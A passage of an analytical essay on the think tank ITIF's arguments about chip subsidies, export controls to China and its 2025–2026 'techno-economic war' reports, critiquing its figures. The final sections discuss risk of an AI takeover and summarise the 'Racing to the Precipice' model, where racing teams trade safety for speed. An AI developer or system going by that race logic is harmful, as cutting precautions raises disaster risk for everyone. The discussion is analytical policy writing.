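It also opposed the Trump administration's plan to take a tenth of Intel in return for the company's grant. ITIF explained that a chip factory costs about 30 percent less to build in Asia, and that the grants exist to offset the incentives other governments offer. If Intel has to issue new shares in exchange for money that Congress meant as a subsidy, it has less incentive to build in America. The administration went ahead and took an $8.9 billion stake, which CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments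 in Strategic Companies* describes as in effect a converted CHIPS grant. Chalfant (2025), in *Uncommon bonds*, reports that one Republican senator called the deal "a step towards socialism", and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for such stakes years earlier. ITIF is right that a grant can't work as a subsidy if the government takes full payment for it, although taxpayers who carry some of the risk do have a claim to some of the profit.

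ITIF has been more enthusiastic about the tax credit than about grants, because a company that builds a factory knows it will get the credit but may not win a grant. In August 2024 Ezell asked Congress to extend the credit to the end of the decade and to open it to firms that only design chips. He also wanted rich countries to consider import restrictions on heavily subsidised Chinese chips.

### How far behind China is

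Ezell made those proposals in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, part of the ten-industry study. He judged that China was about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. He thought some Chinese products were closer in design, citing mainly Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of August 2023, which analysts placed 18 to 24 months behind its competitors. That is thin evidence about China's whole chip design industry, which earned only 8 percent of the world's chip design revenue in 2022 and had no firm among the 25 largest.

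Export controls kept the newest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore made the phone's processor on older machines, printing the pattern in several passes, which is slow and expensive. China's own lithography machines were much further behind. The country's leading manufacturer of them claimed in December 2023 to have built one for 28-nanometre chips, when the leading chipmakers were about to make 2-nanometre chips.

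Ezell writes that China is "rapidly closing the gap", but G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told him that Chinese companies had been two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and still were. If so, China is keeping pace with the leaders but not catching up.

Estimates of 2026 production suggest a much bigger gap in AI chips than a lag of a few years implies. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts US production at the equivalent of roughly 6.89 million NVIDIA B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. Huawei may be able to design a good chip but not produce it in large numbers.

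### The case against controls

The United States restricted sales to China of AI chips and the technology to make them in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Days before the tightening, ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) set out the objections ITIF has made ever since.

Most of ITIF's objections to the export controls follow from the fixed-cost argument. ITIF said China accounted for about a third of all chip sales, far more than American companies could afford to lose. It expected China to retaliate, as China already had by banning some Micron memory chips and restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. ITIF also thought the controls would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, leaving Washington unable to cut off supplies later in response to a war.

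ITIF disputed the argument that export controls weaken China's military, saying that most weapons use older chips, which China can already get. It acknowledged exceptions, such as computers that model nuclear explosions. ITIF's argument is weaker if the concern is AI, because AI developers need advanced computing chips.

ITIF favored keeping export controls on equipment that China could not soon copy, coordinating them with allies, and relaxing them as China came close to making its own. Atkinson made the same case in an ITIF statement (2023) when the new rules came out, and said the question was how to restrict China "without hurting U.S. capabilities".

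The 2023 argument is weakest on whose interests are at stake. ITIF, whose donors include Intel and Qualcomm, wrote that those two companies and Micron would still want to sell more to China if they were state-owned. Perhaps they would, but a government that owned them would also have to consider what the buyer did with the chips.

In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips many of them could buy. In a statement from ITIF (2025), Castro called the original chip restrictions "misguided" and said the new rule made things worse. He argued that countries forced to choose between America and China might choose whichever wasn't threatening to cut them off. He also objected that the rule covered closed AI models but not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, so foreign competitors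 could avoid it. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

### Long's estimate of the damage

In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), ITIF policy analyst Trelysa Long tries to estimate the lost sales. Long starts from world chip sales of $630.5 billion in 2024. China bought 24 percent of those chips, worth $151.3 billion, and American firms supplied 50.7 percent of what China bought, or $76.7 billion. If the firms lost all those sales and still spent 17.7 percent of revenue on research, their research spending would fall by $13.6 billion, or 24 percent. Long also considers partial bans.

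| Share of China sales lost | US sales lost ($ billion) | US research lost ($ billion) | Chinese firms' gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.7 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 38.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Long makes clear that the total ban is hypothetical. The 10 percent row represents a blacklist of particular Chinese companies, and in that scenario research falls by only about 2.4 percent. The 10 percent figure is an assumption, not an estimate of what the existing controls cost.

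Long's model assumes that research and jobs shrink in line with revenue. American firms get 24 percent of their revenue from China, so a total ban reduces all three by 24 percent. That revenue share is well below the "one-third" ITIF used in 2023 and the 36 percent Ezell used in 2024. Long considers it cautious to assume that firms keep spending the same share of revenue on research, since they usually cut that share when revenue falls. But firms could protect research by paying shareholders less. Government could replace some of the money too, although the CHIPS Act's entire $11 billion for research is less than Long's estimate of the loss in one year.

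Long divides the lost sales among other countries according to their current shares of the world market. South Korean firms gain most, with $20.6 billion, and Chinese firms get only 12 percent of the total. ITIF claimed in 2023 that every dollar of American sales in China is "a dollar less the Chinese get", but in Long's model it is 12 cents less. The true figure is probably higher, because Beijing would steer buyers to Chinese suppliers, though China can't yet make many of the chips in question.

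The appendix to ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* adds that Long assumes American firms have the same 50.7 percent share of the Chinese market for every type of chip. That is unrealistic, because their worldwide share is 65 percent in logic chips but 25 percent in memory. The assumption makes little difference overall. Using the American world share for each type instead, the total loss would be about $73 billion and China's gain would hardly change, though South Korea's would fall to about $13 billion.

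Long describes a baseline with a "stable U.S. market share", but her five-year forecasts imply that the American share of China's market falls from 50.7 to about 31 percent even without a ban. More than half of this drop comes from a change in method. For 2024, Long uses China's actual share of world demand, 24 percent, but for later years she uses its ten-year average share, which works out at about 32 percent. In her forecasts, the Chinese market therefore grows by about three-quarters in five years, while American sales there grow by 9 percent.

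Lower research spending never makes American chips worse in the model, so there is no death spiral either, and the industry recovers. After a total ban, American firms' world sales would be $313 billion in the fifth year, close to the $318 billion of 2024, and $429 billion in the tenth. Long warns that American firms could fall behind, and they might, but her assumptions exclude the mechanism that would cause this. The model does show that a complete ban would be expensive.

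### ITIF's two positions in 2026

By 2026 ITIF was arguing that Washington should hold China back. The Hamilton Center's spring 2026 report, *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, dismisses the idea that America can win just by improving its own performance as "wishful thinking". A year earlier Castro had asked for "competitiveness—not containment".

The spring report calls for restricting what China learns from Americans and sells to them, but it opposes cutting off most American sales to China, because Chinese firms would take over the market. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6* (2026) likewise calls for an allied trading bloc to limit China but says total decoupling isn't possible. In the spring report, export controls are one tool among many. ITIF says the Commerce Department should impose a control only if it is certain that China can't get similar technology at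 home or from another country. ITIF also proposes a new version of COCOM, the group of up to 17 countries that coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

Huawei is ITIF's main evidence that export controls fail. Washington put the company on the Entity List in 2019, which restricted what American firms could sell it. Huawei's share of the global telecom equipment market still rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024. Huawei also developed its own operating system, which now has nearly a billion users. American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

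The lost sales are a real cost, but the market share is weak evidence of whether the controls failed, since nobody knows what it would have been without them. A telecom company's success also doesn't show that China can replace NVIDIA. ITIF says Huawei began preparing for American restrictions as early as 2012, so the controls can't have caused all of its drive for independence.

In June 2026 Castro extended the argument to AI. He wrote that five years earlier, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly used NVIDIA's chips and wrote their software for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Uncertainty about future supplies then pushed them towards Huawei, whose sales paid for more research and factories. China is now building its own networking equipment, software tools and AI models around domestic hardware. Castro grants that the controls delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology,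 but he says "delays are not the same as strategic success".

Castro's position mostly fits ITIF's spring report, except on enforcement. The report recommends that the Commerce Department track smuggled chips more aggressively and refer the middlemen for prosecution, while Castro warns against closing loopholes before asking whether the strategy works at all. A government could do both, but it has to decide which to do first.

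### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls answer that China decided to make its own chips long before Washington restricted exports. Ezell agreed in 2024, calling it "a canard" that the controls had set off China's chip drive, and the dates support him. Beijing's 2014 plan called for $150 billion of investment and an end to the country's chip trade deficit by 2030. In 2015 Beijing set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025, though Ezell expected China to reach only 30 percent.

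Ezell also thought the controls had added urgency, which supports a narrower version of Castro's claim. The Chinese government already wanted independence, but Chinese AI companies preferred NVIDIA, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei. Those purchases matter because a subsidised chipmaker improves faster when it has demanding customers.

Ezell's own report contains some of the best evidence that controls can work. The Chinese memory maker YMTC was gaining quickly on its rivals, and Apple had considered using its chips in iPhones. In December 2022 the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List. Within months the company had laid off a tenth of its staff and scaled back its expansion, and Ezell concludes that the listing "appears to have significantly stymied" its progress. The spring 2026 report draws its lesson about export controls from Huawei, but YMTC's case suggests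 that the effect of controls depends on whether a company still needs foreign equipment.

Controls also seem to have limited China's computing power. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips constrains them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, attributes China's constraints in large part to American controls. Rhodium says China has responded by spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. Castro cites the popularity of Chinese models as a sign that the controls are failing. Rhodium's account suggests that China is spreading these models partly to cope with the controls, though a strategy adopted out of necessity can still take customers from American companies. Kennedy's assessment of China's advanced chips also gives little support to the idea that controls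 have already created an equal competitor.

Castro responds that China has an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. This is compatible with the companies' complaints, because the idle machines may be too old or too weak to train the best models.

ITIF has stronger evidence for the cost to American suppliers. Ezell cites a study by Crosignani and colleagues which found that American firms lost Chinese customers after export controls, including customers the controls didn't target, and did not make up for them elsewhere. But lifting the controls might not bring those customers back, because Beijing intends to end some of those sales anyway. Chinese officials have told telecom carriers to phase out foreign processors by 2027 and carmakers to avoid foreign chips if they can, and Castro himself reports that Chinese agencies have opposed a return to American suppliers even when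 Washington relaxed its rules.

This leaves ITIF's own standard, that America should withhold only what China can't get elsewhere. Older and simpler chips clearly don't meet it, and neither would many kinds of test equipment, which Japan also sells. The best AI chips probably do, at least in 2026, if quantity counts and Huawei can make only a few percent of what American companies make.

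## The "techno-economic war" reports and the place of AI in them, 2025–2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, ITIF extended its argument about chips to most of advanced industry. Its *National Economic Power Industry Series* consists of 19 reports: an overview, nine analytical studies, and nine sets of proposals with nearly 200 recommendations. The Smith Richardson Foundation again helped pay for the work. In May 2026 ITIF presented a report with over 100 recommendations for limiting the success of Chinese firms, so probably more than half of the programme concerns holding China back. Experts reviewed the findings on 17 November at ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026).

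### National power industries

Atkinson set out the theory in ITIF's overview, *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve America's Strength and Thwart China's Bid* (2025). He defines national power as a country's ability to stop other states from acting against its core interests and to impose its will on them. An industry contributes to that power if it supports weapons production, or if losing it would let a rival coerce the country. He sorts American industries into four categories.

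| Category | What puts an industry there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | It makes weapons | Guided missiles, tanks |
| Dual-use | It sells to both armed forces and civilians | Semiconductors, electronic displays |
| Enabling | It sustains suppliers and skills that defence and dual-use firms need | Cars, heavy construction equipment |
| Nonstrategic | Losing it would create no serious vulnerability | Furniture, toys, cosmetics, wind turbines |

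Displays are dual-use because fighter pilots' instruments and night-vision goggles use the same technology as consumer goods. Atkinson is content to leave toys to the market: "Kids might not have many toys, but we can live with that."

The enabling category is the most debatable. Like a carmaker, a wind turbine maker buys bearings, castings and power electronics, so the reason for including cars seems to apply to turbines too. In ITIF's *US "National Power Industries" Are in Deep Jeopardy*, the press release for the overview, research assistant Meghan Ostertag says the strategic categories account for just 22 percent of American industries. That appears to be a count of industries, so it doesn't measure how much of the economy the strategy would cover. Ostertag also found that dual-use and enabling industries had the steepest declines in employment, investment and value added between 2007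 and 2022.

Atkinson is unusually clear about what his case depends on. He asks whether the United States needs to be the world's strongest power, whether power comes largely from particular industries, whether China is trying to lead in those industries and able to do so, and whether China's gains come at America's expense. If any answer is no, he writes, existing policies will do. This concedes more than he needs to, because depending on China for a vital drug or missile part would be a reason to act even if Chinese growth did not hurt American firms. It also makes his case depend heavily on the claim that these industries are win-lose, which is the weakest part of his argument, since much of China's growth probably did not reduce output elsewhere.

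### The Chinese "playbook"

Atkinson thinks the Chinese Communist Party follows the same steps in industry after industry:

1. It attracts foreign companies by promising access to the Chinese market.
2. It makes them hand over technology, for example by requiring joint ventures with Chinese partners.
3. It helps domestic firms copy that technology and develop their own. A 2006 government plan listed 402 core technologies to master.
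4. Once domestic firms can supply the whole Chinese market, it shuts foreign competitors out.
5. It subsidises those firms heavily.
6. It helps them win sales abroad, particularly in developing countries.

He puts the subsidies at no less than 1.73 percent of Chinese GDP a year, "or over $400 billion". The percentage matches the CSIS estimate for 2019, which came to almost $250 billion. The $400 billion figure implies a Chinese economy of about $23 trillion, well above its size at market exchange rates. It probably adjusts for lower prices in China, so it is a poor guide to what the money can buy on world markets. But the percentage may be much too low, since the International Monetary Fund's later estimate starts at 4 percent.

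Atkinson also cites a German institute's finding that 99 percent of listed Chinese firms received direct subsidies in 2022. This shows how widespread the subsidies are, but not how large. His figure for the carmaker BYD, over $3.7 billion that year, gives a better sense of their size.

China's intentions are harder to establish. Atkinson quotes the 2015 Made in China plan, which aims to "seize the commanding heights" of manufacturing, and a 2013 speech in which Xi Jinping predicted that socialism would prevail over capitalism. Su replies that China never planned to dominate world industry and sought self-reliance only because American sanctions forced it to. But Beijing set its targets for chip independence years before the main controls, which undercuts Su's argument. ITIF claims that China wants both to lead and to ruin everyone else. *Crafting a National Power Industry Strategy in Response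 to China's Industrial War* (2025), an ITIF event announcement, says the party is out to weaken American industries "if not destroy" them. The documents Atkinson quotes are good evidence of ambition but much weaker evidence of a plan to destroy. Whatever China intends, the lost sales do the same harm to a company with high fixed costs.

### From winning to not losing

In 2024 ITIF still thought the United States could win. *A Techno-Economic Agenda for the Next Administration* (2024) urged the next president to restore "unparalleled" American techno-economic power, and that September ITIF called for enough investment "to win the techno-economic war". By the November 2025 overview, Atkinson's aim had become "not losing". In ITIF's *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War* (February 2026), he went further, writing that it was too late to stop China from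 catching up with the world's leaders in most of these industries and that America "still will likely lose" even if Washington acted boldly.

He gives three reasons: China has a much larger workforce, its high savings can fund far more investment, and its one-party government puts national power ahead of living standards. All three were just as true in 2024. Most of the newer problems on his list are American, including cuts to federal research and the alienation of allies, so his view of Washington may have changed as much as his view of China.

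The meaning of "not losing" isn't always clear. In February Atkinson wanted to stop the "absolute erosion" of American and allied capabilities. In the November overview he wanted the United States to keep "superior capabilities" relative to China, and he proposed measuring success partly by America's share of world output. If American output grew more slowly than China's, the United States could meet the February goal but fail the November one.

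How much American output would have to grow depends on which goal Atkinson means. In *Measuring What Matters*, his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Atkinson (2026) said output in ten advanced industries would have to grow by $1.5 trillion to match China's as a share of GDP. Matching China's total output would take far less, and avoiding an absolute decline would require no growth. Su cites ITIF figures of 24.9 percent of world output for China and 22.3 percent for the United States, a difference of roughly $300 billion.

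Su uses the same figures to argue against talk of Chinese "aggression", because the United States and its allies together still produce 55 percent of the total. The point is reasonable for the present, but ITIF's warning is mainly about the trend in those shares.

### Three views Atkinson rejects

Atkinson divides his opponents in Washington into three camps. One camp, the "engagers", wants to preserve cooperation with China. They argue that China's growth makes the world richer, that nobody can deal with climate change without China, and that confrontation could end in catastrophic conflict. Atkinson quotes a 2019 open letter in which more than 100 scholars called fears that China would displace America as global leader "exaggerated".

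He answers that two decades of trade and dialogue did not moderate China's behaviour, and that China's persistent trade surpluses reduce GDP elsewhere. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who expected trade to liberalise China, but the scholars' claim was about how dangerous China is, and it could be right even if engagement changed nothing. The surpluses reduce GDP elsewhere mainly when the countries buying Chinese goods have idle workers and factories.

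The "deniers" expect China to falter because of its ageing population, debts, housing bubble and wasteful state companies. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made perhaps the best-known version of this case in *Danger Zone* (2022), arguing that China's power was near its peak. Atkinson says the camp counsels patience, but Brands and Beckley wanted the United States to prepare urgently because they thought a country that feared decline might soon take greater risks.

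Atkinson objects that Chinese companies will keep their subsidies and protected markets "regardless of GDP growth rates". That is too strong, because a stagnant economy leaves a government with less to spend. His better point is that Chinese rivals could drive Western companies out of the market before a slowdown comes.

The third camp, the "innovationists", would give up older industries and rely on American research and start-ups to create new ones. Simon Johnson and Elisabeth Reynolds of MIT hold a moderate version of this view. They think America can keep its technological lead by investing in research in fields such as semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing and drones, according to MIT News' *How the US Could 'Win AI' But Lose the Tech Race*, a summary of their June 2026 article for Bloomberg.

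Atkinson complains that most innovationists don't care which industries succeed. That doesn't apply to Johnson and Reynolds, who name the industries they favor. Atkinson's stronger objection is that American inventors developed televisions, solar panels and batteries, but other countries ended up making them. When the factories leave, suppliers and skilled workers go too, which makes the next invention harder to produce at home. Of his replies to the three camps, this one has the best evidence.

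### What ITIF would change

Atkinson wants the government to spend about $100 billion a year on tax incentives and direct support for at least a decade. Each year's spending would be nearly twice the CHIPS Act's total of $52.7 billion for semiconductors. He accepts that consumers would pay more for some goods and that some investors would earn less.

ITIF considers finance the most important area for reform. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 3* argues that founders and professional managers once built companies for the long term, but shareholders have pressed for quick returns since the 1980s. In the early 1980s the average American company had 20 institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, which owned 13 percent of its shares. By the early 2010s it had 152, which owned 55 percent. A 1982 rule also made it legally safer for companies to buy back their own shares, which returns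 cash to investors. ITIF proposes tax changes to keep more earnings inside companies, measures to steer private money towards strategic industries, and public investment funds.

Short-term investors can't be the whole problem, because the same financial system put an estimated $605 billion into American AI companies between 2014 and 2024, long before most could expect a profit. Investors may avoid factories simply because competing with subsidised Chinese producers is unprofitable. If so, making companies keep their earnings would not lead them to build factories, and the public funds and import limits ITIF proposes would achieve more than its tax changes.

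Atkinson told the senators to abandon the post-war research model, in which scientists choose their own subjects. He would direct more federal money to applied research in national power industries, because most of the benefits of basic research spill over to other countries. He also wants closer screening of Chinese science students. Federal research support has fallen from 1.86 percent of GDP at the height of the Cold War to about 0.62 percent, which supports the case for more money.

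The case for redirecting public research money toward applied research is weaker. Atkinson quotes a review by Cockburn and Henderson to show that public research does not displace private research. They found a high rate of return to public science in the life sciences. But biopharmaceuticals is one of the two industries he names as America's strongest, so their finding is also evidence for the system he wants to replace. Companies also capture more of the benefit from applied research, so government money spent there is more likely to pay for work they would have done anyway.

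In trade, ITIF wants binding agreements with allies to strengthen each other's strategic industries and weaken China's. Atkinson credits Donald Trump with warning about China but thinks the president's current tariffs do harm, because they treat furniture the same as semiconductors, raise the cost of parts for American manufacturers and push allies towards Beijing. He told the Senate that an alliance could, for example, limit sales in the West of jets from COMAC, China's state-owned airliner manufacturer, which would leave Boeing more money for its next generation of aircraft. Boeing would gain little from this now, because Chinese firms have made little headway in commercial aircraft, but the limits would be easier to impose before Western airlines depend on COMAC.

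Critics doubt that such a policy would work. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that American trade restrictions since 2018 have barely altered China's path while costing American companies and consumers a good deal. Atkinson agrees that pressure won't change Chinese policy, but his aim is to reserve enough of the allied market for Western firms to cover their fixed costs, which could work without any change in Beijing. It would need the allies' cooperation, though, and Su says Europeans fear becoming economic vassals and India does not want to be a tool. Su has an obvious interest in the alliance failing, but an agreement to buy more expensive goods for the sake of American strategy would be hard to win support for in any country.

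ITIF's August 2026 proposals on drug ingredients are more modest. They would reduce dependence on China through tax incentives, import limits, government purchasing and a strategic stockpile. Some security problems can be solved more cheaply by stockpiling than by rebuilding an industry, at least where the goods keep well and a crisis would be short.

All of this would require a capable government, and ITIF says Washington doesn't have one. Atkinson writes that officials usually come from law or general economics and know little about particular industries, while Chinese officials spend whole careers on industrial policy. The October 2026 report in the series therefore deals with how to organise and staff the government for this work. Free-market economists have long cited officials' ignorance of industries as a reason not to attempt industrial policy. ITIF could answer them by asking Congress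 to build the expertise before it commits $100 billion a year, but it also insists that time is short, which is an argument against waiting.

Su thinks the war talk is partly a device to pass domestic reforms that Americans would resist in peacetime, and expects financiers and scientists to block them anyway. Atkinson's own account of American history is close to this. He says the United States transformed its economic policy after the War of 1812, the Civil War and the Second World War, and that each time war overcame the resistance of interest groups. He hopes the country can do so this time without a physical war.

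### AI as one industry among many

AI is one of dozens of sectors that Atkinson counts as important to national power. In his Senate testimony, he includes it among the ten industries from the 2024 study and again describes China as near the American level. He also reports that China produced 17.8 percent of the world's AI publications in 2024 and received 20.6 percent of the citations, while the United States produced 7.3 percent and received 12.6 percent. These figures imply that the average American publication received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

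Atkinson also testified that China had 1.9 times as much venture capital investment as the United States in 2025, or 3.9 times after adjusting for prices. These figures look doubtful because they are hard to reconcile with the seven-to-one American lead in AI investment that ITIF reported in 2024, unless they include a great deal of Chinese state money.

Atkinson has warned repeatedly against relying on AI alone. In a post of 22 October 2026 on ITIF's *Publications* page, he argues that the boom in chips and data centres is not a manufacturing recovery, because overall manufacturing output is stagnant. On 20 November he wrote that AI is important but that Americans need to focus on other advanced industries too. The fixed-cost argument supports his view, because a lead in AI models does not help a machine-tool maker recover sales it has lost to a Chinese rival.

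But treating AI as one industry on a list could understate its importance. If AI systems come to do much of the research in chips, drugs and materials, the country with the best systems could gain in all those fields at once. Atkinson's point about televisions and batteries would still apply, since someone has to make what the AI designs. The value of that lead would then depend on whether AI also makes factories cheaper to build and run in America. Castro is more interested in this possibility and wants a national strategy to spread robots and AI through the economy.

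### China as an argument against AI rules

In the overview, Atkinson says American economic policy should be organised around not losing strategic industries, rather than around other aims he names, including social justice, stopping climate change and keeping "AI from taking over". Ranking national power above preventing an AI takeover makes sense only if a takeover is very unlikely, because a country that lost control of its AI would lose its power as well.

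In a September 2026 report on regulation, ITIF called American rules "a major headwind" for industries competing with China and said incremental reform won't be enough. Since ITIF counts AI among those industries, the argument covers AI rules too. Atkinson added in October that conflicting rulebooks and resistance to new technology were helping China win. A week earlier, he had attributed "techno-doom" panics to the human brain's tendency to respond to uncertainty with fear before reasoning. That may explain why some people worry about AI, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

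Castro discusses proposals to slow AI in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published on 16 November 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's centre for data policy. He describes an emerging alliance between the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. He expects its agenda to include pauses in AI development, bans on new data centres and broad rules on model safety, and warns that together these would hold back American AI companies. A pause would directly cost several of ITIF's donors money, because they sell AI models or the chips that run them. Castro does support some safeguards, including more federal money for AI safety research and the government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He also thinks data centres should pay their fair share of electricity costs.

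Others reject the idea that regulation and progress are opposed. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that casts AI rules as needless bureaucracy. Another objection is that racing itself makes AI more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set this out mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

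Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The trailing team can win only by being more reckless, and its willingness to do so depends on how much it would hate to see the other team win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this "enmity" and also measure it from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to the size of its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

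The model is very simple, but it gives some support to each side. Describing the contest as a war that America must not lose raises enmity, which makes both countries less careful. But a larger lead makes the leader safer. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the chance of disaster drops back to 40 percent even with enmity at 1. Someone worried about safety could therefore want the United States to stay well ahead of China, provided it used the lead to be careful and not simply to go faster.

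If America still dominates AI, as ITIF believes, it has some room to slow down. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, takes roughly this position, provided Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Atkinson objects to seeking China's cooperation on AI governance, asking why the United States should be "the supplicant" when China has an equal or greater interest in the problem. But if China's interest is that strong, a mutual slowdown should be easier to negotiate than he implies.
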